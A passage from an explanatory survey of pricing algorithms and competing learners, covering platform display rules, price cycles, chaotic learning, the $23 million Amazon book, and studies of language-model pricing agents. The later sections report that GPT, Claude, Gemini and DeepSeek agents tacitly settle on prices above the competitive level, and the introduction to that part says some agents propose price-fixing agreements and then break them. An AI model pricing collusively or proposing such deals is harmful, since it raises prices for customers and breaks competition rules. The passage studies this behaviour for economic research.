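Take the medium case, and suppose the recommender goes from showing two products to showing all three.

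1. With two places for three sellers, a seller that raises its price risks disappearing from many customers' lists. Its sales collapse, and its program lowers its estimate for the higher price.
2. With three places, every seller always appears. The recommender can still move an expensive product down the list, but customers who particularly like that product will find it and buy it.
3. Raising the price therefore costs fewer sales than before. The programs' estimates for high prices go up, and the average price rises by 44%.
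4. Customers can now choose from all three products, but the higher prices cost them more than the extra choice is worth.

When the products are very different, step 2 matters more because more customers stick with their favourite, and the average price doubles. When the products differ only in price, the average price rises by 6% and the third product leaves customers slightly better off. Going from one product to two helped customers in all three cases, even though prices rose, so showing as few products as possible isn't best for them. The simulations had only three sellers, so showing all of them removes the threat of exclusion. A platform that shows 20 products out of 500 could still exclude many sellers.

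### Steering customers to sellers that cut prices

*Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2020) studies display rules meant to make sellers compete. The simpler rule, price-directed prominence, shows customers only the cheapest products, as in the example above. In theory, it benefits customers in a competitive logit market if the platform shows more than about 37% of the products, but it always harms them if sellers fully collude whether or not the rule is in place.

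The rule makes collusion only slightly harder to sustain. With two sellers, full collusion requires a discount factor of at least 0.5 under the rule, compared with about 0.40 in the standard logit market without it. The programs in these simulations use 0.95, well above both thresholds.

The paper therefore proposes a second rule, dynamic price-directed prominence, that also rewards past price cuts. The cheapest seller gets the display slot and keeps it in later periods, as long as it doesn't raise its price and no rival undercuts it by more than a fixed margin. In the two-seller market, suppose that margin is 2 and the sellers are colluding at a price of 5, each earning 18.75. One of them charges 4.90, wins the slot, then lowers its price to 2 and stays there. Its rival can't undercut it by more than 2 without charging a negative price, so it keeps the slot and earns 24 in every period.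 The rival has no way to punish it, so breaking the agreement is profitable however patient the sellers are. Both sellers can see this from the start, so they compete for the slot immediately, and in theory the price falls to cost.

Johnson and colleagues tested both rules on two Q-learning programs, using the logit market from the pricing experiments and a version with more similar products. They also varied the share of customers the rule applied to, and the rest saw both products.

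| Rule | Products | Change in price | Change in consumer surplus | Learning settings in which customers gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | As in the standard market | −7% | −7% | 13% |
| Simple | More similar | −8% | +35% | 83% |
| Dynamic | As in the standard market | −18% | +25% | 68% |
| Dynamic | More similar | −15% | +75% | 80% |

The price and surplus figures for the simple rule come from applying it to every customer. Those for the dynamic rule come from applying it to the share of customers that worked best (96% and 99%), so they somewhat overstate its performance. The last column covers 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration, with each rule applied to 70% of customers. With three sellers in the standard market, the simple rule helped customers in none of these combinations, while the dynamic rule helped them in 98%.

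The programs did not compete prices down to cost, although the theory predicts that they would under the dynamic rule, partly because they had trouble learning how the rule worked. When the rule applied to all customers, its benefits shrank sharply. The seller without the slot then earned nothing at a wide range of prices, so its program could not tell which of them was better. The programs also couldn't see who held the slot. When the researchers added that information to the state, the best gain in consumer surplus in the standard market rose from 25% to 50%. A display rule for learning programs has to make their profits respond to price over a broad range, and telling sellers how the rule works probably helps.

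In the published version of the paper, Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023) similarly conclude that rules work better when they remember past prices and treat sellers unequally, because this stops the pricing programs from taking turns in the top position and splitting the profit. But unequal treatment might be awkward for a platform that regulators expect to be neutral.

### Does the platform want low prices?

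All of this assumes that the platform wants to help customers. In simulations by Xu and colleagues, sellers' revenue was 55% lower under the utility-maximising recommender than under the revenue-maximising one, so a platform that took a fixed share of revenue would earn 55% less commission. In the two-seller example, where the price is zero, it would earn no commission.

Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023) show in their supplement that a platform paid by commission would gain from steering if competitive prices are already above the level that maximises revenue, which happens when sellers' costs are high enough. In the two-seller market with a unit cost of 8, showing only the cheaper product would lower the price from 8.67 to 8 and raise combined revenue from 23.1 to 24. Steering reduces revenue when costs are near zero, and the platform always loses if the sellers keep colluding under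 the simple rule.

Lower prices could also attract more customers to the platform. In the 2020 simulations, the dynamic rule reduced revenue per customer. With similar products, the platform would still break even if each 1% gain in consumer surplus brought in 0.3% more customers. In the standard market, it would need 2% more, which seems high. A platform that charges a fixed fee per sale has a better reason to steer, because its profit depends on how many units are sold, not on their price.

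### Letting the platform learn its own rule

*Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms* (Brero, Lepore and colleagues, 2022) uses reinforcement learning to find the platform's rule for choosing which sellers to display. The platform sets a price threshold, which may depend on the prices sellers have just posted, and shows every seller at or below it. The platform's reward is consumer surplus.

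If a platform learned at the same time as the sellers, their behavior would keep changing as it tried to learn from it. Brero and colleagues avoid this by making the platform commit to a rule first. In each training episode, two Q-learning sellers learn from scratch for 50,000 periods under a fixed rule. The platform collects its reward only after this, over 30 further periods, and then adjusts the rule. It therefore judges a rule by how sellers behave after they have adapted to it. Without this structure, the learned rules did no better than dynamic price-directed prominence.

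With it, both sellers charged the lowest available price above their cost, and customers could see both products. Consumer surplus came close to 0.94, the highest level possible with the five prices available to sellers. In the same market, consumer surplus would be about 0.72 at the competitive price of 1.47 and about 0.33 at the monopoly price.

This result is less impressive than it sounds, because a platform that knows sellers' costs can simply refuse to show anyone who charges much more than cost. But such a cap fails when costs change. In one test, sellers' costs rose after training, and rules with a single fixed threshold excluded every seller, leaving customers with nothing to buy. Rules that took posted prices into account did much better, provided the platform had sometimes faced random prices in training.

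In *Stackelberg POMDP*, Gerstgrasser, Brero and colleagues (2026) study a platform that doesn't know sellers' costs. Unit costs are either 1 or 1.5, with equal probability, and the platform must choose one rule for both cases. They trained 25 rules and compared them with the best rule of each of two simpler types, found by testing every version on the list of prices. One is a price cap of 1.55. The other shows both sellers if they charge at most 1.31, mostly shows only the cheaper one between 1.31 and 1.55, and shows no seller above 1.55.

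| Rule | Consumer surplus, cost 1 | Consumer surplus, cost 1.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap | 0.643 | 0.643 | 0.643 |
| Rule with two limits | 0.828 | 0.643 | 0.736 |
| Learned rules, mean | 0.805 | 0.590 | 0.697 |
| Best learned rules | 0.867 | 0.643 | 0.755 |

On average, the learned rules beat the fixed cap by 8.4% but did worse than the rule with two limits. Five of the 25 learned rules did worse than the cap. The best ones beat the rule with two limits because they led low-cost sellers to a price of 1.31 more reliably, although that price is the equilibrium under both kinds of rule. The two kinds differ mainly in how they treat sellers with unequal prices, which the sellers' programs pass through while they explore. Training against learning sellers gives the best rules this advantage, but it may disappear if the sellers use another algorithm.

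### When programs set prices and advertising bids together

Sellers on large marketplaces can also buy a place at the top of the page. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) simulates two Q-learning programs that each choose a price and an advertising bid in every period. The higher bid usually wins the sponsored slot. Some customers have high search costs and look only at that slot, while the rest compare both products.

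If all customers compare products, the sponsored slot is worthless and the pricing and bidding algorithms can coordinate only on prices. They charge about 1.70, above the competitive price of 1.47. As more customers look only at the sponsored slot, the algorithms' prices eventually fall below the competitive level.

This can happen in the two-seller market. Suppose every customer looks only at the slot, so the seller that wins it sells 15 − 1.5p units at price p.

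1. Competing sellers bid against each other until advertising costs the winner, say, 2 per sale.
2. The winner treats this like any other cost. Its most profitable price is 6, at which it sells 6 units and earns 24 after paying for the advertising.
3. If both programs learn to bid almost nothing, each still wins the slot half the time. The winner's best price is now 5, at which it sells 7.5 units and earns 37.5.
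4. Customers pay 5 instead of 6, and the sellers earn more. The platform loses its advertising revenue but collects commission on larger sales.

Sellers that coordinate on prices want higher ones, but coordinating on bids lowers the bids, which reduces sellers' costs and therefore the best price to charge. Zhao and Berman prove that when enough customers look only at the slot, even sellers that fully colluded on both prices and bids would charge less than competing sellers. The proof doesn't cover what programs learn, but Zhao and Berman expect learning programs to end up somewhere between full competition and full collusion, as they did in the simulations.

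The competitive price in this comparison includes the cost of competing for advertising. Zhao and Berman's results also imply that fully colluding sellers never charge less than competing sellers would if the platform sold no advertising. Customers gain because the programs undo part of the price increase that the advertising auction caused.

The model uses a first-price auction, the format in which bidding programs learned to bid low in earlier simulations. Amazon uses a variant of the second-price format, though Zhao and Berman cite evidence that programs learn to bid low in that format too. In their model, the platform gains little by setting a minimum bid, because the programs then coordinate even more on low bids. Raising the commission recovers some of the lost revenue and still leaves customers better off than under full competition.

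Zhao and Berman looked for the effect in Amazon search results for 2,382 keywords, collected from April 2024 to April 2025 and covering more than two million products. They estimated search costs from how sales changed with a product's position on the page. They couldn't see which sellers used pricing algorithms, so they counted a seller as using one if its price had a correlation of at least 0.3 with the market average. By that measure, about 31% did. More algorithm use was associated with higher prices where search costs were low and with lower prices where search costs were high. The pattern remained after they controlled for product category.

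This fits the theory, but Zhao and Berman describe the evidence as correlational and cross-sectional. It compares different markets and doesn't follow what happens when sellers adopt algorithms. Prices can also move together because sellers share costs or run sales on the same days. The measure covers only prices, so we can't tell from it whether anyone's software had learned to bid less.

### Ranking modules with a shared reward

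Sellers' programs have conflicting goals, and a platform may also run several learning systems of its own. *Learning to Collaborate* (Feng et al., 2018) describes a system for Taobao with separate ranking modules for the site's main search and for search inside individual shops. Shoppers often use one search after the other, so what the first module shows affects sales from the second.

Suppose the main search can show one of two products. On average, the first brings in 2.00 in immediate sales, while the second brings in 1.00 but leads shoppers to a shop where they spend another 1.50. If the main search is rewarded only for its own sales, it learns to show the first product. If both modules share a reward for total sales, it can learn that the second is worth 2.50.

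Feng and colleagues gave the modules a shared reward and let them pass messages about what the shopper had done so far. They trained the modules with a common estimate of how well their joint decisions worked. In live tests, overall sales were higher than when the modules learned separately.

A shared reward removes the conflict between learners, but each must still determine how its own choices affected the total while the others keep changing. The common estimate helps with this. Whether customers benefit depends on what the learners share. In the two-seller market, two pricing programs rewarded for their combined profit would earn the most by charging 5, so neither threats nor learning errors would be needed to keep the price there.

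## When do competing learners fail to settle?

Competing learners can fail to settle when they react too strongly to each other, even if each would settle against a rival that never changed. Smaller learning steps fix this in some markets. In other cases, learners circle an equilibrium forever however slowly they learn, or behave so irregularly that nobody can forecast them. Almost all the evidence comes from mathematics and simulations. The best-known real case, a book that reached a price of $23.7 million on Amazon, appears to have involved no learning.

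### Two learners that overshoot

The price cycles in the 2020 simulations by Calvano and colleagues ran under policies that had stopped changing. Learning itself can also go on forever. Suppose each seller in the two-seller market adjusts its price gradually, by looking at how its profit responds to a small change. Seller 1's profit rises at a rate of 10 − 4p1 + p2 as it raises its price, so in each round it changes its price by

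s × (10 − 4p1 + p2),

where s is the step size. Seller 2 uses the same rule with the prices swapped. When both charge 3.33, the bracket is zero and neither moves.

If seller 2 stays at 3.33, each round multiplies seller 1's distance from 3.33 by 1 − 4s, where s is the step size. With a step size of 0.45, this factor is −0.8, so seller 1 overshoots every time but lands a little closer. Seller 1 settles for any step size below 0.5.

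When both sellers learn, each round multiplies the gap between their prices by 1 − 5s, where s is the step size. At s = 0.45 this factor is −1.25, so the gap changes sign and grows by a quarter each round. The sellers settle only if s is below 0.4.

| Round | Seller 1, rival fixed at 3.33 | Seller 1, both learning | Seller 2, both learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.53 | 3.53 | 3.33 |
| 1 | 3.17 | 3.17 | 3.42 |
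| 2 | 3.46 | 3.50 | 3.19 |
| 3 | 3.23 | 3.13 | 3.52 |
| 4 | 3.42 | 3.58 | 3.09 |
| 5 | 3.27 | 3.03 | 3.64 |
| 10 | 3.35 | 4.26 | 2.40 |

In round 4, seller 1's price is too high and seller 2's is too low. Seller 2's low price puts seller 1's best price below 3.33, so seller 1 cuts its price by more than it would against a rival whose price was fixed, and overshoots by more. Seller 2 likewise raises its price too far. The more the sellers affect each other, the smaller their steps have to be for prices to settle. If a seller gains c units of sales when its rival raises its price by 1, the limit on step size is 2/(4 + c).

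If prices have to stay between 0 and 5, the swings stop growing and become a permanent cycle in which one seller charges 5, the other charges 0.91, and they swap prices every round. Each earns about 8.3 per round on average, compared with 22.2 at the competitive price. A developer who had tested the program against a rival with a fixed price would have seen nothing wrong with a step size of 0.45. Someone who looked only at the average of the two prices in the table would also have missed the problem, because that average is back at 3.33 by round 10.

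### Edgeworth price cycles

Some of Klein's Q-learning programs produced Edgeworth price cycles, in which they undercut each other step by step and then the price jumped back to a high level. The economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole described such cycles in 1988, in a model where two firms take turns setting prices and the cheaper one gets every customer.

Suppose the platform shows customers only the cheaper of the two products, so the cheaper seller sells 15 − 1.5p units at price p. The sellers take turns setting prices, which must be whole numbers no higher than 5.

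1. Starting from 5, they undercut each other to 4, 3, 2 and 1. Each cut wins the whole market for a period. A seller that charges 4 against 5 earns 36.
2. At 1, a further cut would bring in nothing. A seller that matches its rival's price of 1 earns 6.75 per period.
3. A seller that jumps back to 5 earns nothing for two periods. But once its rival has moved up to 4, it can charge 3 and earn 31.5.
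4. Each seller would rather the other jumped first, because the one that waits gets to charge 4. The price may therefore stay low for some time.

If a seller jumps as soon as it can, customers pay 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1 in turn, an average of 2.2. The competitive price would be at most 1 if the sellers set their prices simultaneously.

Maskin and Tirole's cycles, unlike most of Klein's, are an equilibrium, so neither firm could gain by behaving differently. Economists have reported Edgeworth cycles in petrol markets in many countries and in auctions for search advertising, though weekly average prices often hide them. Maskin and Tirole's 1988 model involves no learning, so a cycle in price data doesn't show that a learning program set the prices.

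### Chaos in a children's game

A chaotic system follows fixed rules but never settles into a repeating pattern, and tiny differences in its starting point grow until long-range forecasts are useless. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, found chaos when two players learn rock-paper-scissors. As a business example, they imagine two broadcasters choosing a programme for the same time slot, when viewers prefer sports to news, news to drama, and drama to sports.

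Each player in their model chooses rock, paper and scissors with certain frequencies. The frequency of a move grows in proportion to how much better that move does than the player's average. A win scores 1 and a loss −1, and the researchers varied the score for a tie. In the only Nash equilibrium, both players choose each move a third of the time. But if one player uses slightly too much rock, the other shifts towards paper, which makes scissors attractive to the first, and so on.

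| Payoff from a tie (player 1, player 2) | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0, 0 | Regular loops that never reach the equilibrium |
| 0.25, −0.25 | Chaos from three of the five starting points reported |
| 0.5, −0.5 | Chaos from four of the five |
| −0.1, 0.05 | Players go from rock to paper to scissors and stay longer with each move |
| 0.1, −0.05 | The same, but the time spent on each move is irregular |

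Smaller steps wouldn't help here, because the model already assumes infinitely small ones. In the first three rows, one player's gain is always the other's loss. The players still earn the same on average as they would at the equilibrium, but their payoffs vary more from round to round.

Sato and colleagues argue that regular loops are unlikely to last among intelligent players. If a rival's learning follows a simple pattern, a player can predict the rival's next move and exploit it. Chaos removes that opportunity, so they conjecture that sufficiently sophisticated learners will end up either at the Nash equilibrium or in chaos.

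### Games with many possible moves

Rock-paper-scissors might be a special case. To find out how common such behaviour is, Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, simulated two players with 50 possible moves each and random payoffs. Each player keeps a score for every move. In each round, the player shrinks the old score by a fraction α and adds the move's average payoff against the rival's current mix of moves. A second parameter, β, sets how strongly the player favours high-scoring moves.

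Learning usually settled when the two players had short memories (a large α) and one player's gain was roughly the other's loss. It usually failed to settle when memories were long and the players' payoffs were unrelated. Their strategies then cycled or became chaotic, and a move that was played often for a while could later have a probability as low as 10^−72. Total payoffs changed in bursts separated by quiet periods, much as prices do in financial markets. Galla and Farmer suggest that such bursts may be a general feature of complicated games.

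Later work found non-convergence in smaller and larger games. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) reports chaos when each player has only two moves, and *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (2016) finds that complex behaviour becomes more likely as players are added. *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) proves that no learning process that meets a few basic requirements can reach a Nash equilibrium in every game.

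Pricing may be less prone to chaos than these random games. According to the 2016 paper, when players' payoffs tend to rise and fall together, the game is complex because it has many possible resting points. In the two-seller market, the sellers' profits have a correlation of about 0.69 if both prices are drawn at random between 0 and 5. This is only a rough guide, because market profits follow a pattern, unlike the random payoffs in these studies. But it fits the pricing simulations, where programs usually settled and the main uncertainty was which price they would settle on.

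Failing to settle can even keep prices high. Banchio and Mantegazza describe spontaneous coupling, in which the programs can't stay permanently at a cooperative price that isn't a Nash equilibrium, so they keep leaving it and coming back.

### Predictors that change what they predict

Many learning systems make predictions that other decisions depend on, rather than choosing prices directly. If several hedge funds predict that a share will rise and buy it, their purchases change the price they were trying to predict. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) models this with predictors that divide a total weight of 1 among several indicators. The more weight they give an indicator, the less it predicts the outcome afterwards. Each predictor has an influence, which might represent a fund's capital, and keeps adjusting its weights to reduce its recent error.

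They prove two results:

- For given amounts of influence, the predictors converge to the best available weights if they all learn slowly enough. The proof also requires that their learning rates aren't too different and that the model meets some technical conditions.
- With two indicators and the same fixed learning rate for everyone, there is a level of total influence above which the system is chaotic. However small the learning rate, enough additional predictors will push the system past that level.

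In one simulation, the best weight on the first indicator is 0.7, total influence is 14 and the learning rate is 0.05. Starting from 0.20, the weight moves to 1.00, 0.84, 0.39, 0.98 and 0.47, and never settles. By the model's formula, the weight would stay near 0.7 only if the learning rate were below about 0.032 or, with the learning rate still at 0.05, if total influence were below about 8.5.

This result depends only on total influence, so one very large fund could cause the same chaos as many small competing ones. Competition makes chaos more likely in practice if each new fund adds influence and none slows down to compensate.

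*Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2025) extends this kind of analysis to very large populations whose members learn at different speeds. The members repeatedly choose between two options that get worse as more people use them, such as two roads. If the roads differ and people adapt fast enough, traffic becomes chaotic. The average number of people on each road still converges to its equilibrium value, but everyone's average travel time can be longer than at equilibrium.

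Suppose 70% of drivers use the main road in equilibrium. If the share swings between 50% and 90% from day to day, it still averages 70%, but the average delay is 19% longer because crowded days add more delay than quiet days remove. In rock-paper-scissors, by contrast, chaos didn't worsen the average outcome. The drivers would all prefer less congestion, so a shared interest in a good outcome doesn't guarantee that learners will find it.

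### Retraining on current users

Recommenders and other services often retrain on data from their current users. In earlier models, this retraining tends to converge when users choose the service that predicts them most accurately. Shekhtman and Dean (2024), in *Strategic Usage in a Multi-Learner Setting*, show that it can fail to converge when users want a favourable decision, whether or not it is accurate. Their main example is online lending, where applicants go to whichever lender will approve them.

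Suppose there are two lenders and each applicant has two scores, income and payment history, which are either good or bad. Only applicants with two good scores will repay.

1. Lender A approves everyone with a good income, and lender B everyone with a good payment history. Applicants with only a good income therefore borrow from A, and those with only a good history borrow from B.
2. A's bad loans all went to people with a poor payment history. It retrains on its current customers and now approves people by payment history alone. B's bad loans all went to people with a low income, so it switches to income.
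3. The applicants who won't repay swap lenders, and both lenders make the opposite mistake in the next round. This goes on forever.

If each lender also keeps its old data, it sees both kinds of bad loan by the second round and learns to require two good scores. Shekhtman and Dean prove that with any amount of memory, every service classifies all its users correctly after a finite number of rounds, and the people it should reject have left. This happens because a service that keeps the data from a mistake never repeats it, and only a limited number of combinations of user and service can produce a new one.

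The proof assumes that some model classifies everyone correctly, that users know how each service decides, and that services don't change their model without a reason. It also covers only error measures in which a larger benefit to someone who should be rejected always counts as a larger error.

In a simulation with real data on genuine and forged banknotes, two of five services without memory were still oscillating after ten rounds. With memory, all five settled after four rounds. A simulation of bank account fraud gave a similar result, but Shekhtman and Dean first removed the cases that a simple model couldn't classify. Real fraudsters also change their methods, which would make old data less useful.

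Memory helps in this lending example but made learning less stable in Galla and Farmer's games. A borrower who won't repay is a bad risk for every lender, so old data stays correct. In a game, a move's payoff depends on what the rival is doing now, so old scores partly reflect how the rival used to play. Under Galla and Farmer's learning rule, a long memory also lets scores build up, which makes players react more strongly to any lasting difference in payoff between moves.

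### The $23 million book

In April 2011, the biologist Michael Eisen noticed two Amazon sellers offering new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print genetics book, for $1,730,045.91 and $2,198,177.95, according to Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*. He worked out that each seller was setting its price as a fixed multiple of the other's. The seller profnath charged 99.83% of bordeebook's price, and bordeebook charged about 127% of profnath's, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011). January Magazine's *The 23 Million Dollar Book* (2011) gives the second multiplier as 1.27059, which matches the ratio of the two prices above.

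One round of both rules raises the price by 26.8% (0.9983 × 1.27059 = 1.268). Ten rounds take bordeebook's price from $2,198,177.95 to the peak of $23,698,655.93. Eisen watched the prices from 8 to 18 April, which fits one round a day.

Each rule makes some sense by itself. Now I Know's *The Making of a Million-Dollar Fly* describes Eisen's theory that profnath owned a copy of the book and wanted to slightly undercut its competitor. Bordeebook probably had no copy and relied on its better customer ratings to attract buyers. If someone ordered the book, bordeebook would have to buy one elsewhere, so it needed to charge more than profnath.

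Prices grow without limit under such rules whenever the product of the two multipliers is above 1. In the two-seller market, a seller's best reply rises by only 0.25 when its rival's price rises by 1. The product there is 1/16, so sellers who reply to each other in turn quickly reach a price of 3.33.

Eisen recounts in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 Book About Flies* that profnath's price fell to $106.23 on 19 April, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97. From there, the same rules would take 51 rounds to bring the prices back to their peak. The case shows that interacting rules can destabilise a price without any learning. A program that learned from its sales might have stopped raising its price much earlier, since it would have sold nothing at such high prices. A price cap would certainly have stopped the increases.

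### Traders that plan ahead

In financial markets, some traders can profit by making prices less stable. Dou, Goldstein and Ji, whose simulated trading programs learned to trade less aggressively, have since studied programs that also plan several steps ahead. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes a market with a few informed speculators and many positive-feedback investors, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall.

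Suppose good news raises the value of an asset from 100 to 110. Speculators buy until the price reaches 115. Trend-followers see the rise and buy too, which pushes the price to 125. The speculators then sell to the trend-followers, who lose money when the price falls back to 110.

This is hard to coordinate because each speculator wants to sell before the others once the price is at 125. Also, if one of them buys too little at the start, no large bubble forms, so the others have no good way to punish it. Even so, when trend-following was strong, the planning programs learned to create bubbles and unwind them together without communicating. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, reports that ordinary Q-learning programs, which only react to past results, did not produce the same pattern. Planning therefore made prices more volatile in these simulations, whereas the earlier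 programs mainly made them less informative.

*Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) also finds that learning agents can amplify trend-following, in a model where a formula sets the price. It notes that De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann had already shown that rational speculators can do this, so the risk isn't unique to AI. The paper derives a threshold at which market makers stop providing liquidity. It gives the Flash Crash of 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes, as an example of liquidity disappearing in a spiral, but doesn't attribute the crash to learning algorithms.

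There is no evidence that learning algorithms have disrupted an actual market. Goldstein explains that researchers can't compare markets with and without these algorithms because no available data show which traders use which ones. He still considers the simulations credible because a program, unlike a person in a laboratory, doesn't know that it is in an experiment. That is a fair point, but the simulated market may still differ from a real one. The bubbles depend on trend-followers, who might change their strategy or run out of money if they kept losing to speculators.

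## Do language-model agents set collusive prices?

Agents built on language models often charge well above the competitive price in simulated markets, usually within a few dozen periods and without any instruction to cooperate. The size of the gap depends on the model and on small differences in its instructions. When the agents can exchange messages, some also propose price-fixing agreements, and some then break them. Researchers know much less about why the agents behave this way.

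### Agents that arrive trained

A large language model is trained on an enormous amount of text to predict how a passage continues, then trained further to follow instructions. A firm can use one to set prices by sending it a text prompt that states the goal and lists past prices, sales and profits. The model replies with a price, and the next prompt includes the results. The model doesn't change between prompts, so it can adapt to the market only through the information in the prompt, which usually includes notes it wrote in earlier periods.

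Slow learning is therefore not the obstacle it was for Q-learning. The pricing experiments below lasted 200 or 300 periods, which is 8 to 13 days if prices change every hour, and prices often settled much sooner. The language model also sets the price itself, whereas a Q-learning table set it in the experiment by Arslan and colleagues.

### Two prompts, two price levels

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two OpenAI GPT-4 agents set prices in the logit market of Calvano and colleagues, where the competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.92. They gave each agent its unit cost, its own notes, and the last 100 periods of both sellers' prices and its own sales and profit. They did not tell it the demand formula or that its rival was a computer program, and the agents could communicate only through their prices.

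Both versions of the prompt made long-run profit the top priority. The first added that the agent "should not take actions which undermine profitability". The second encouraged riskier experiments and mentioned that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". The researchers ran each version 21 times, with 300 periods per run, and averaged the results over the last 50 periods.

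Prices ended up above the competitive level with both prompts. With the first, profits came close to the monopoly level, and prices sometimes exceeded the monopoly price. With the second, the average price was 1.69 (a collusion index of 0.48), and the profit gain was 0.55. When the researchers asked, agents with the first prompt consistently confirmed that lower prices sell more, so the gap came from what the prompts emphasised rather than what the agents knew.

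Impatience had sharply reduced the profits of Q-learning programs, so Fish and colleagues changed the second prompt to state that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. The average price fell only from 1.689 to 1.685, and the agents' plans became more likely to mention price wars. This is a mild test because the prompt didn't specify how strong the preference should be, and a slightly impatient seller can still gain from collusion.

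When one seller used the first prompt and the other used the second, both charged more than the competitive price, but the seller with the second prompt charged less than its rival and earned more. A merchant who saw this might switch to the second prompt, even though sellers earn more when both use the first prompt than when both use the second.

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the test of the first prompt with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model than GPT-4, which dates from 2023. The average price was 1.79, a collusion index of 0.70, but the profit gain was only 0.43. The profit gain would have been 0.89 if both sellers had always charged 1.79. The median price, 1.72, was below the average price, and the median profit was above the average profit, so a few runs with very high prices probably lowered the average profit.

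### Does fear of price wars keep prices up?

In their plans, the agents sometimes warned against starting a price war, more often with the first prompt. To test whether these warnings affect prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the runs to an early period, replaced one agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it choose a price again. The new price was 0.039 higher on average, about 4% of the monopoly margin over cost. Sentences about undercutting lowered the price by 0.038. The researchers erased the agent's other notes in both cases, so the deletion alone can't explain why the price rose in one and fell in the other.

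This is good evidence that an agent's written plans influence what it charges, which can't be assumed because a language model's explanations don't always match what drives its answers. It is weaker evidence that fear of price wars is the main cause of the high prices. The effect was larger with the second prompt, at 0.058, but that is only about a quarter of the gap between that prompt's average price and the competitive price. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned a price war.

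Fish and colleagues also found that agents tended to lower their prices after a rival did, and they consider this pattern consistent with a reward-punishment scheme. After a rival cut its price by 0.10, agents given the first prompt cut theirs by about 0.01 in the next period, and agents given the second prompt cut theirs by even less. But a seller maximising its current profit in this market would respond with a cut of about 0.04, so the pattern doesn't show that the agents were making threats.

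### Low bids in auctions

Fish and colleagues also had two GPT-4 agents bid repeatedly in a first-price auction for an item worth the same to both. After each auction, the agents learned the lowest bid that would have won. In Banchio and Skrzypacz's study, this information led Q-learning bidders to bid close to competitively, but it didn't reliably have that effect on the GPT-4 agents. Agents told in the prompt that lower bids mean lower payments each earned an average of 11.5% of the item's value per auction, out of a possible 50%. Agents told that higher bids win more often bid almost the full value and earned 0.6%.

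### Markets with different models

Competing firms may well buy pricing software built on different models. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) simulated a logit market with four sellers, using the cheapest current models from Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and the Chinese company DeepSeek, with reasoning turned off or set to the minimum. The agents received a shortened version of the first prompt above and couldn't communicate. With four sellers, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05.

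Lee ran each of eleven market compositions 20 times, with 200 periods per run. A run counts as settled if prices changed in at most five of the last 50 periods. The paper's "collusion index" uses profit, so it appears here as the profit gain.

| Sellers | Average price | Profit gain | Runs that settled (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 | 19 |
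| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 | 14 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 | 14 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 2.06 | 0.35 | 1 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 | 16 |
| Two Claude, two GPT | 1.55 | −0.04 | 3 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | 1.55 | −0.11 | 2 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 | 5 |

In the all-GPT markets, the average price was far above the monopoly level. So few customers bought at such prices that the sellers lost too, which made the profit gain look like that of a fiercely competitive market. The GPT agents kept adjusting their prices towards their rivals' without settling, and two of them were enough to keep prices changing in most mixed markets.

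Gemini and Claude together reached a profit gain of 0.92, although nobody had trained them to play against each other. Changing competitors may therefore hinder collusion much less for language models than for Q-learning programs.

### Who sets the price and who profits

The models started with prices above the competitive level. In the first period, before there was any history, every Gemini agent charged 3.00 and every Claude agent 2.50, both above the monopoly price. DeepSeek averaged 2.74 and GPT 1.87. In markets with Gemini or Claude, prices then fell, mostly in the first 30 periods, until those two models largely stopped reacting. Lee argues that Gemini keeps a market's price up because it starts with the highest price and still has the highest price when it stops cutting.

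Gemini profited less from this than its rivals did. In the markets it shared with DeepSeek, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. By charging six cents less, DeepSeek achieved a profit gain of 0.87, against 0.59 for Gemini. Across the two-model markets, DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Lee compares this to price leadership, in which one firm keeps the price high while others charge slightly less and take its customers. The order changed slightly when all four models competed, with Claude (0.16) just ahead of DeepSeek (0.12).

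There is little sign of punishment in the later periods. After period 30, when a rival first priced at least a cent below an agent, Gemini agents cut their price in the next period only 22% of the time, and Claude agents 18% of the time. A seller could exploit this. If all four sellers charge the monopoly price and one cuts to 1.50, its profit rises from 0.20 to 0.34 for as long as the others do nothing. Lee observed only the undercuts that the agents chose to make, so a large cut might provoke a stronger response.

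The effects of mixing models are uncertain. In the study's main test, none of the seven differences between a mixed market and the average of its single-model counterparts remained significant after Lee corrected for multiple comparisons. The Gemini and GPT pairing had a profit gain of 0.05 in the first ten runs and 0.65 in the next ten. Larger models, or the same models with more reasoning, could also behave differently.

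### When agents can send messages

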